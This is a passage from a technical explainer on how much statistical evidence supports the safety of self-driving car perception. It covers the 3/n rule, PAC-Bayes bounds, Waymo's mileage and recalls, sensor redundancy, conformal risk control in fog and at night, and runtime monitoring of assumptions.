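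p = (L · ln 2 + 3)/n.

Suppose training produces a detector that has no failures on n independently drawn scenes and can be described in L bits, using a prefix-free code fixed before the data are seen. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on the distribution those scenes came from is at most p = (L ln 2 + 3)/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up.

The formula distinguishes memorising from learning. Even if the lookup table needed only one bit per scene, L would be at least n and the limit would never fall below 69%, however many scenes the table contained. The limit is also weak for real detectors. A detector with a million one-bit parameters would need 693 million failure-free training scenes for a limit of 0.1%. With KITTI's 7,481 scans, its limit would be far above 100% and therefore vacuous.

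*PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct") bounds refine this idea. The engineer fixes a probability distribution over networks before seeing the data, and the bound depends on how far training moves away from it. This distance replaces L · ln 2, and the bounds also allow for some training errors. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined PAC-Bayes bounds with compression. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) obtained non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 but call the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. Using part of the data to choose the starting distribution can tighten the bounds, but García-Pérez and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 this amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data.

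The newest results come from language models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) leave a large pretrained model unchanged and train only a tiny add-on. For one model with eight billion parameters, they reduced the description of the add-on from 576 bits to 80. By the formula above, 10,000 failure-free examples would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.6% instead of 4.0%. Across the five models they tested, the strength of the guarantee depended more on the complexity of the add-on than on the size of the pretrained model.

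The same approach might work for a detector whose backbone was trained on other data, since the theorem covers any model that software can rebuild from an explicit code. But at ten scans a second, a failure rate of 0.6% per scan means one failure every 17 seconds. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the distribution the detector meets in operation, and Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation whenever that distribution changes.

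### The 3/n rule

Testing on separate data removes the complexity term. The detector is fixed before anyone looks at the test scenes, so there is only one candidate, L is zero, and the limit after n failure-free trials is about 3/n. The exact limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, but the difference is negligible for large n. For a limit of 0.1%, a detector needs 3,000 failure-free test scenes, compared with the 693 million training scenes above. With one failure, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and with five to 10.5/n.

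The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate is above 3/n, a failure-free test happens less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3/n, which would require a judgement about how likely different rates were before the test.

Suppose a detector processes 10 million test frames without missing a car. The upper limit on its miss rate is then 3 in 10 million per frame. At 10 frames a second, the vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit allows 0.0108 misses an hour, or about one every 93 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day could have 108 misses a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. The 10 million frames cover only 278 hours of driving, and a test without failures can't rule out a failure that occurs, on average, once in a period three times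 as long as the test.

#### Frames from the same drive

The calculation treats the frames as independent, but consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A detector that misses a grey car at the kerb will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Suppose the 10 million frames come from 1,000 drives of about 17 minutes each. Counting each drive as one trial is safer, and it gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of drives with a miss. The limit is still about one affected drive every 93 hours, but the miss can now last for one frame or for the whole drive. Tracking software can fill in a single missing frame, but a car that goes undetected for ten seconds is a serious danger.

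Drives can also depend on each other. If all 1,000 took place in one city on the same 20 dry days, they count as only 20 trials for any failure that depends on the weather, and the limit is 14% of days. Even this limit assumes that future days resemble the 20 test days, which is a weaker form of premise E1 from the safety case for enlarged boxes.

#### Tests used more than once

Engineers rarely test only one detector. If they test 20 unrelated versions that are all slightly worse than the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The counting argument corrects for this by raising the limit to (3 + ln k)/n for k versions fixed in advance, which is 6/n for 20 versions and about 10/n for 1,000.

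This correction is too small if the engineers use each result to design the next version. If they learn only "pass" or "fail" in each of 20 rounds, there are about a million possible sequences of results, each leading to a different detector, and the limit rises to about 17/n. If they look at the missed cars and add them to the training set, the test scenes become training scenes, and the lookup table would then pass too.

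Missing labels also weaken the evidence from a failure-free test. Annotators and detectors probably both tend to overlook small, dark or half-hidden objects, and when both overlook the same object, the test doesn't count the failure.

#### New software

A test result applies only to the version tested. After an update to the weights or the code around them, the sample size n strictly speaking starts again at zero. Engineers often assume instead that the new version is at least as good as the old one, which is plausible on average but can be wrong for a particular situation.

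Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled its software in December 2025. Some vehicles had stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo said that it had fully deployed the corrected software by 17 November 2025. Most of the reported incidents happened after that date, so NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The count shows that the problem persisted, but it doesn't show by itself that the update had no effect, because the fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026.

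### Proving safety by the mile

Software engineers encountered the 3/n rule long before self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 units.

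Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a *prior*, a judgement of how likely each failure rate is before the test. If all failure rates seem equally likely beforehand, then after T failure-free hours each rate r has a weight of e^(−rT), and the probability of another T failure-free hours is exactly one half. Under this prior, a system that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of running for another year without one.

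Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an autonomous vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

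#### Using prior evidence

These figures don't account for anything engineers know before road testing begins. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2019) include such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor has to state only part of a prior, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that part.

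Suppose simulations and design reviews make an assessor 90% confident that a vehicle's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate h. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly h/10 with a probability of 90% and just above h with a probability of 10%. After m miles without a death, the odds in favour of the lower rate grow from 9 to 9 · e^(0.9hm). They reach 19, which corresponds to 95% confidence, after 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

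With an initial confidence of 50%, the vehicle needs 300 million miles, and with 10% it needs 524 million. Prior evidence therefore saves testing only if it is strong. If the assessor's 90% is too optimistic, so is the result after 76 million miles, and a failure-free record of that length is too short to reveal the mistake.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The human figures come from police reports, exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

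*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises another based on insurance claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also published an earlier comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

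| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| | | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Property damage | 88% |
| | | Bodily injury | 92% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Police-reportable crashes | 68% |
| | | Injury crashes | 81% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 82% |
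| | | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% |

The overall results all show a reduction, although individual cities differ. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The size of the reduction also depends on assumptions, such as Waymo's estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for this, and without the correction its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also announced that at least 841 people avoided injury, but it calculated this number as the difference from an estimated benchmark rather than by counting people.

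The figures imply that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. For three observed crashes, the rule for small numbers of failures gives a 95% upper limit of 7.75, so the reduction is at least 86% if the human benchmark is accurate. This is strong evidence about the vehicle on the surface streets where it operated. It doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because Waymo counts fatal and serious crashes together. The miles are also spread across many software versions.

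#### What it shows about the detector

The record is much weaker evidence about perception. If the vehicles averaged 25 mph, they drove for about 10.9 million hours, and a detector that missed one car every 93 hours would have missed about 117,000 cars in that time. Waymo's figures imply 183 crashes with injuries. Even if a missed car had caused every one of them, only one miss in 640 would have led to an injury crash. That is quite possible, because most misses last for a moment, concern cars that aren't in the way, or are corrected by another sensor or the tracking software. We therefore can't use the mileage to distinguish such a detector from one that never misses.

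Many of the crashes probably have nothing to do with detection. Almost half of those with injuries were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, which include cases where another driver runs into the back of the Waymo. A detector could also get worse without visibly changing the crash figures, if the rest of the vehicle compensated.

### Gates and chains

A low average crash rate can also hide a systematic problem with rare objects. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and no injuries. Some vehicles had hit gates, chains or parked cars, and others appeared to have ignored traffic signals or signs. A month later, NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected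 to avoid".

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). NHTSA had cited seven of the collisions, and Waymo reported the other nine. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had already released improved software in November 2024 and installed it across the fleet by late December, so the recall mainly fulfilled a reporting requirement. The report says the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gives no figures.

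Waymo had driven about 57 million driverless miles by January 2025, so the 16 collisions come to roughly one every 3.5 million miles. A million-mile test would have had a 75% chance of including none. A fleet would have to drive about 10.6 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision, which is the 3/n rule solved for n. A labelled dataset may not reveal the problem, however large it is. The PIXOR evaluation on KITTI counts only cars, so a missed chain wouldn't lower the detector's score.

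Waymo's recall report attributes the collisions with chains to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, and its field for the cause is empty. The recall therefore does not prove that the detector missed the chains. A better detector would not have prevented a collision in which the software detected a chain but wrongly treated it as passable.

Later recalls include clear examples of this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers vehicles that detected a possibly flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers vehicles that drove into freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Two more recalls followed in November 2026, for closed freeway lanes and for places where people direct traffic by hand,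 as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it does not measure how the vehicles perform on freeways.

After one Waymo vehicle drove around a stopped school bus, the regulator, NHTSA, concluded in its *PE25013 Open Resume* that similar incidents had very probably happened before, because the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week.

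### Redundant sensors

If a direct test takes billions of hours, engineers can try to divide it into smaller ones. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, propose this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They want perception to make at most one dangerous error in a billion hours. Their vehicle has three separate sensing channels, for example camera, radar and lidar, and follows the majority, so it makes an error only if at least two channels do. The argument has three steps:

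1. Each channel makes a dangerous error in a given hour with a probability of at most p.
2. Any two channels make one together with a probability of at most c · p². If they fail independently, c is 1.
3. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong with a probability of at most 3 · c · p².

With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the result is 3 in 10 billion, which is better than the target. By the 3/n rule, confirming p takes 300,000 failure-free hours, and the same drives can provide these hours for all three channels. That is one ten-thousandth of the three billion hours a direct test needs.

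The saving depends on c. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is difficult for every channel, perhaps because of dense fog, and each channel fails in 1% of these hours and at no other time. Each channel's overall failure probability is then 1 in 100,000, as required. But even if the channels fail independently within the fog, two of them fail together in 1 of 10,000 difficult hours, or 1 in 10 million hours overall. This makes c equal to 1,000, and the majority is wrong about 300 times as often as the target allows. The test is unlikely to reveal this problem, since a given pair would fail together an average of only 0.03 times in 300,000 hours.

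Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipate the objection. They require only approximate independence and argue that the sensors fail for different reasons. Metal objects can confuse a radar but not a camera. Bad weather affects both cameras and lidars, but a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report objects that aren't there, and two different errors don't form a wrong majority. This argument from physics is reasonable, and c may well be small for many kinds of failure, but the argument doesn't provide a number for c.

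Butler and Finelli had already rejected a similar argument for software. Engineers hoped that several programs, written separately for the same task, would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 programs and a million inputs, and found that programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that no practical experiment could establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Confirming directly that each pair of the three sensing channels fails together at most once in three billion hours would take nine billion hours, three times as long as testing the complete system.

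Engineers can test more efficiently when they know a shared cause of failure. In the fog example, two channels fail together once in 10,000 hours of fog, so 30,000 hours of testing in fog would probably reveal the problem. But engineers can't plan such a test for a weakness nobody has thought of. For instance, camera and lidar detectors often learn from the same labels, and if the annotators never drew a box around a chain, both may have learned to treat it as background.

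## Calibrated miss rates and what fog and night do to them

A failure-free test bounds the miss rate of a detector as it stands. Engineers can also start by choosing what share of objects the detector may miss, the *miss budget* β, and then use labelled images to find a class threshold t that keeps the miss rate within it. This method works for any detector and leaves the network's weights frozen. Its proof needs one strong assumption, that images on the road resemble the labelled ones, and fog and darkness break it.

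### Choosing the threshold

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on labelled examples to put a guaranteed margin around its next prediction. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to averages such as the share of missed objects.

Take n labelled images that played no part in training, the *calibration images*. Let Lᵢ(t) be the fraction of labelled objects in image i for which the detector has no matching box with a score of at least t. The method selects the highest threshold t that satisfies

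(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ β.

The extra 1 stands for the next image on the road, whose loss is unknown but can't exceed 1. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, the losses may add up to at most 19, an average of 19.2%. If they add up to 18.6 at t = 0.30 and to more than 19 at every higher threshold, the method selects 0.30.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next image is at most β if the n + 1 images are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution.

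1. Suppose we also knew the labels of the next image. Let t* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most β.
2. The selected threshold t meets this condition too, because the formula replaces the next image's loss with the largest possible value. So t is at most t*. Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so the next image's loss at t is no larger than at t*.
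3. The value of t* depends on the collection of n + 1 images and not on which of them came last. Each image is equally likely to be the last one, so the expected loss of the next image at t* equals the average over all n + 1 images, which is at most β.

Step 2 fails if a lower threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to 1, whatever the budget. If a lower threshold never increases the loss and the losses vary smoothly with t, the expected loss is at least β − 2/(n + 1), so the method leaves little of the budget unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to use some of what is left.

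The theorem also requires every image's loss to be within the budget at the most permissive setting. Detectors violate this condition because an image whose only pedestrian the network never finds has a loss of 1 at any threshold. We can fix this by adding a last setting that treats the whole image as occupied and so misses nothing. If no ordinary threshold meets the budget, the method selects this setting and the vehicle has to stop.

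### How many images a budget needs

Even if the detector misses nothing in calibration, the left side of the formula is still 1/(n + 1), so n images cannot support a smaller budget.

| Miss budget β | Fewest calibration images | Average loss allowed with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 19.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | impossible |

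Under the 3/n rule, the same failure-free images would support only a limit about three times as high. The 3/n rule gives 95% confidence about one particular detector, whereas conformal risk control averages over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. A detector calibrated on one particular set can therefore exceed the budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 4,000 images to calibrate a network that lists the kinds of object in a photograph, with a budget of 10% for missed kinds. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share of missed kinds was 9.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, so the measured share was probably above the budget in nearly half of the splits.

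### Guarantees that leave out missed objects

Most conformal methods for detectors calibrate the margin around a box. For each of n labelled cars, the engineer measures how far the predicted box would have to grow to cover the label. For 90% coverage with 99 cars, the margin is the 90th smallest value. A margin equal to the largest of the n values covers the next car with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for 999 cars. This gives the Fraunhofer safety case's measured enlargement rule the guarantee it lacked, provided engineers measure the enlargement factors on held-out cars.

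A margin for one class may be too small for another. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, therefore compute a set of classes that contains the true one with 99% probability, then use the largest 90% margin of any class in the set. They multiply the two probabilities to get 89.1%, which assumes that the steps fail independently. Without this assumption, adding the failure rates gives 89.0%, only 0.1 percentage points lower.

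When the box step was tested alone on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the conformal intervals contained 88% of the labelled boxes, against a target of 90%. Intervals from an ensemble of five detectors, a common way of estimating uncertainty, contained 21%. The conformal intervals were much wider, averaging about 55 pixels compared with 12. Fixed margins also covered large objects less often than small ones. Margins that grow with the network's estimate of its uncertainty can fit more closely. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) used such margins on three driving datasets and raised IoU by up to 19% without losing coverage.

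Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only objects that the detector finds. Their calibration uses only objects with a predicted box whose IoU with the label is at least 0.5, so it leaves out objects with badly placed boxes as well as objects with none. If a detector finds 70 of 100 cars and the margins cover 90% of those, 37 of the 100 cars are not fully covered.

### Counting the missed objects

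*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) includes missed objects in the guarantee. Its method, SeqCRC, calibrates the class threshold first, then the box margins and class sets. It pairs every labelled object with the nearest reported box. An object without its own box counts as uncovered unless the margins enlarge a neighbouring box enough to cover it, and an image without any boxes has a loss of 1.

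Using the same images for both steps would break the symmetry in the proof, because the margins depend on a threshold that these images have already determined. SeqCRC solves this by calculating two thresholds, a cautious one that the vehicle uses and an optimistic one that sets the margins. The cautious threshold is calculated with an assumed loss of 1 for the next image. The optimistic one is calculated with an assumed loss of 0, so it keeps fewer boxes. The threshold t* from the proof always lies between the two, so the margins are large enough. This method requires the budget for the margins to exceed the budget for the threshold by at least 1/(n + 1).

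The first step, called "recall", compares the number of boxes with the number of objects. It ignores where the boxes are, which only the second step checks, so its guarantee is weaker than the name suggests. If an image contains four pedestrians and the detector places four boxes on parked cars, the loss in the first step is zero.

Andéol and colleagues calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. With a budget of 2% for the first step, the detector DETR kept 18.9 boxes per image. With a budget of 5% for the second, the boxes had to grow by about 6% in width and height to cover 95% of a label's area on average. When the loss instead counted every label that stuck out of its box, they had to grow by about 58%. Only this stricter loss measures whether a box contains the whole label. SeqCRC puts no limit on false alarms.

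Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated the experiment with YOLOv8x, a large detector. They kept 11.5 boxes per image, compared with 11.7 in the original, but in one configuration their boxes grew by a factor of only 1.24 rather than 4.54. They suspect a bug in the published code that places boxes far from the objects because it doesn't remove the padding around images when it processes several at once. When they processed eight images at a time on a smaller sample, the factor rose to 4.70.

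The measured losses stayed close to their budgets whether or not the boxes were misplaced, because calibration enlarged the boxes until they covered the labels. A valid conformal guarantee is therefore not evidence that the detector or the code around it works well.

### An average over images

Suppose 90% of a vehicle's images are clear and 10% are foggy. A detector that misses 12% of objects in clear images and 92% in fog has an average loss of 20%, so it meets the budget. The average also ignores distance, so a missed pedestrian 10 m ahead counts as much as a missed car on the horizon in an otherwise identical scene.

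Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual image. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose we want an interval for the distance to the car ahead that is correct with 95% probability for every possible image. Earlier work had proved that such an interval must have infinite expected length at almost every image, except images that have a positive probability of occurring exactly. The calibration set almost never contains the same image, and without assumptions even a very similar one provides no information about the distance. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) also derives this limit, by treating conformal prediction as a statistical test.

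A weaker aim is to protect every group that makes up at least a share δ of all images (this δ is not the tolerance in Cheng's loss). Lowering the overall failure rate to β · δ keeps the rate in each such group at or below β. For example, if failures affect at most 0.2% of all images, a group with a 1% share has a failure rate of at most 20%, even if every failure falls within it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this aim with essentially shorter intervals. A failure rate of 0.1% in every group with a 0.1% share therefore requires an overall rate of one in a million, and at least 999,999 calibration images.

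This limit applies to arbitrary groups. Engineers can do better for groups they name in advance, such as fog or night, by calibrating on each group separately. *ReCIRC* (2026) instead estimates how the risk changes from one input to the next, so its guarantee for an individual input depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### A 20% budget in bad weather

Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x in real bad weather, without retraining it and with a budget of β = 0.2. They counted an object as found if a box of the same broad class (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) had an IoU of at least 0.5 with its label.

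The first dataset, DAWN, contains traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% budget in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. With a separate threshold for each condition, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The extra 1 in the formula would produce about this gap to 20%, since with 128 calibration images, half of the 256 usable fog images, the average loss may be at most 19.4%.

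Darkness had a much larger effect. On BDD100K, a large driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, the upper figure is 1,170 false boxes a second. Tracking software could remove those that flicker, but a planner that treated the rest as obstacles would hardly find a free path.

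Even at a minimum score of 0.001, the detector had no matching box for 11% to 18% of the objects, so no threshold can meet a budget of 10%. A budget of 20% probably forces the threshold close to the minimum in the hardest conditions, which would explain the false alarms at night.

#### What driving requires

At a 20% miss rate and ten frames a second, a detector misses a car in view about twice a second on average. This is more than 600,000 times the limit in the earlier test example, one miss every 93 hours. Misses in consecutive frames tend to go together, so the detector is much more likely to miss the car for a full second than if misses were independent, when this would happen about once in ten million seconds.

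The 20% budget includes distant objects that don't affect the vehicle yet. A budget for only the objects within braking distance would be more relevant to safety, and the detector could probably meet a stricter limit for them. The amount of data would still restrict how low that limit could be. Even if engineers used all 256 fog images for calibration and the detector missed nothing, they could not support a budget below 0.4%.

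#### Setting the price of a false alarm

Taylor and colleagues also propose fixing how many false alarms count as much as one missed object, instead of fixing the miss rate. Suppose an engineer accepts ten false alarms to avoid one missed object. If a box contains a real object with probability p, keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds p misses, which count as much as 10p false alarms. The software should therefore keep every box with a p of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. A second model, trained on BDD100K, estimates p from the detector's outputs.

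This rule needs no weather label, but it doesn't guarantee a miss rate, and bad weather also distorts the probability estimates it uses. In the fog images, 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut-off were real objects. Because the model's estimates were too low, the rule dropped real objects that it should have kept under the chosen exchange rate.

### How much a shift can add to the miss rate

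Images from a night drive are not exchangeable with a calibration set collected on clear days. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct labels for each input stay the same. This happens, for example, when a fleet records a larger share of night images than its calibration set contains, provided those images look like the night images in the set. In *concept shift*, the correct labels for an input change.

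Fog can cause both. In clear weather, when an image shows an empty grey road, the road is almost always empty. In fog, the same image may come from a road with a car on it, which the annotator labelled with the help of lidar.

Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the expected loss using the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The expected loss is at most β plus the sum of the distances between each calibration image's distribution and that of the next image after calibration. This sum grows with the amount of data. With 1,000 calibration images, a distance of only 0.001 for each adds 100 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous.

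If all calibration images are independent draws from one distribution, and the next image is independent of them, the bound needs only the distance d between that distribution and the next image's. Calibration fixes the threshold before the next image arrives. At a fixed threshold the loss lies between 0 and 1, so its averages under the two distributions differ by at most d. The expected loss is therefore at most β + d.

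Suppose 10% of the calibration images are foggy, and in winter the share rises to 15% while everything else stays the same. Then d is 0.05, and the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 20% to 25%. On a drive entirely in fog, the probability that an image is foggy is 1 instead of 0.1, so d is at least 0.9 and the bound exceeds 100%. The measured miss rate for a single threshold in fog was 25.1%, so the bound can be far too pessimistic.

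Using it also requires an upper limit on d, which nobody knows for real camera images and their labels. Engineers can train a classifier to tell two sets of images apart, but its accuracy gives only a lower limit on d.

### Remedies and what each has to know

#### Weighting the calibration images

Under covariate shift, engineers can give more weight to calibration images that resemble those met in operation. Let w(x) be the *density ratio*, which says how many times as frequent an image x is in operation as in calibration. For the next image x, the condition becomes

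(w(x₁) · L₁(t) + … + w(xₙ) · Lₙ(t) + w(x)) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ β.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images are foggy, but half of the images in operation are. A foggy image then has a weight of 5 and a clear one a weight of 0.56. The smallest possible budget for a foggy image rises from 0.1% to 5/1,005, or 0.5%, because the calculation now depends heavily on 100 images. If the calibration set contained no fog, no weights could correct for its absence.

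Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays within β if the weights are correct. Engineers can estimate the unknown density ratio from unlabelled images, but the proof doesn't cover the error in that estimate. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which extends the guarantee to calibration sets that keep growing, also assumes that the weights are given. In the example, two weights are enough only if the foggy and clear images in operation each look like those in the calibration set. Even with perfect weights, the budget applies to the average over the new mix, so the detector can still miss more than 20% in fog.

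#### Measuring how far the errors move

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* that the total-variation distance ignores where two distributions differ. They instead use the *Wasserstein distance* W, the average distance the values of one distribution have to move to produce the other. When W is computed on a model's errors, coverage changes by at most √(2 · D · W), where D is the highest density of the calibration errors.

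Suppose the errors in a car's position are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, so D is 1 per metre, and fog increases each error by 2 cm. The bound allows coverage to fall by √0.04, or 20 percentage points, although coverage actually falls by at most 2 points. To keep the bound below one percentage point, W must be less than 0.05 mm.

To compute W, engineers need the errors in fog, which requires labelled fog images that they could simply use to recalibrate instead. Xu and colleagues also derive a version based on the shift in the inputs and labels, but it needs a limit on how fast the error can change with the input, which is hard to compute for a large detector and usually very loose. The distance is more useful as a training objective. Xu and colleagues used it to reduce the gap in coverage to 3.2% on six datasets on subjects such as traffic and epidemics. All of these tasks predict numbers,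 whereas a missed object has no position error to measure.

#### Letting the model label the new images

Unlabelled images of fog are easy to collect, and the model's own predictions could serve as their labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) tried this with image classifiers in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*. Where the classifier was uncertain, they replaced its prediction with a random label, which enlarged the sets of classes that the method outputs. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered appearance and added noise, aiming for sets that contain the true class for 80% of the images.

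| Noise strength | Coverage, calibrated on original photographs | Coverage, calibrated on the classifier's own labels | Average number of classes in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 90.1% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 51.5% | 90.9% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 78.4% | 4.8 |

The method restores most of the coverage, but under the strongest noise it narrowly misses the target, even with prediction sets of almost five of the ten classes. The proven bound depends on the size of the shift and on how fast the classifier's outputs can change with the input, and engineers have to know or assume a limit for both. The method also doesn't transfer directly to missed objects, because when a detector labels its own images, any object it overlooks is absent from the labels too, and the miss is never counted.

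#### A threshold for each condition

Calibrating separately for each condition, as in the weather experiment, avoids the need for distances and density ratios. It requires enough labelled images for every condition, and those images must be exchangeable with what the vehicle meets in that condition, so a calibration set from light fog gives no guarantee in dense fog. Thresholds for four types of weather by day and by night require eight calibration sets, each with at least 999 images for a budget of 0.1%.

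The vehicle also has to identify which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not reliably separate fog from the other conditions. A vehicle without this information could always use the lowest threshold. It would then stay within the miss budget in every calibrated condition, but false alarms would rise to the worst night's level on every night, and clear days would have unnecessary ones too.

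## Which assumptions can be monitored while driving

A separate threshold for fog keeps the miss rate within its limit only if the vehicle can tell that it is in fog. The other guarantees also depend on assumptions that can hold in one scene and fail in the next. A *runtime monitor* checks such assumptions while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when one appears to fail. The assumptions it can check depend on what the vehicle can observe.

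| Assumption | Guarantee that needs it | Can the vehicle observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted box is no larger than the size cap. | Fixed buffers in the zero-loss lemma | Directly, from the predicted length and width |
| The scan's features are within ξ of those of a stored scan. | Region guarantee from the robust loss | Directly, by measuring the distance |
| The vehicle is inside its ODD. | Any guarantee stated for the ODD | Partly, from maps, clocks and weather sensors |
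| New images are exchangeable with the calibration images. | Calibrated miss rate | Indirectly, because a series of images can provide evidence against it |
| Two sensing channels rarely fail together. | Redundancy argument | Indirectly, because disagreements are visible but shared errors are not |
| The IoU with the true object is at least q. | Enlarged boxes that cover the object | No |
| The label covers the object. | Every step from label to object | No |
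| The recorded label is still correct for the new scene. | Region guarantee | No |

The vehicle could check the last three assumptions only if it knew where the objects really are. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with ordinary runtime verification, where a program can often measure the state it has to check. A monitor for a lift can measure whether the doors are closed, but a vehicle has no independent record of the pedestrians ahead. It therefore can't directly recognise a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class or a wrong size. Monitors have to use indirect signs, such as unusual activity inside the network, a physically impossible box, a car detected in one image but not the next, or conflicting readings from a second sensor.

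### Comparing new images with the training data

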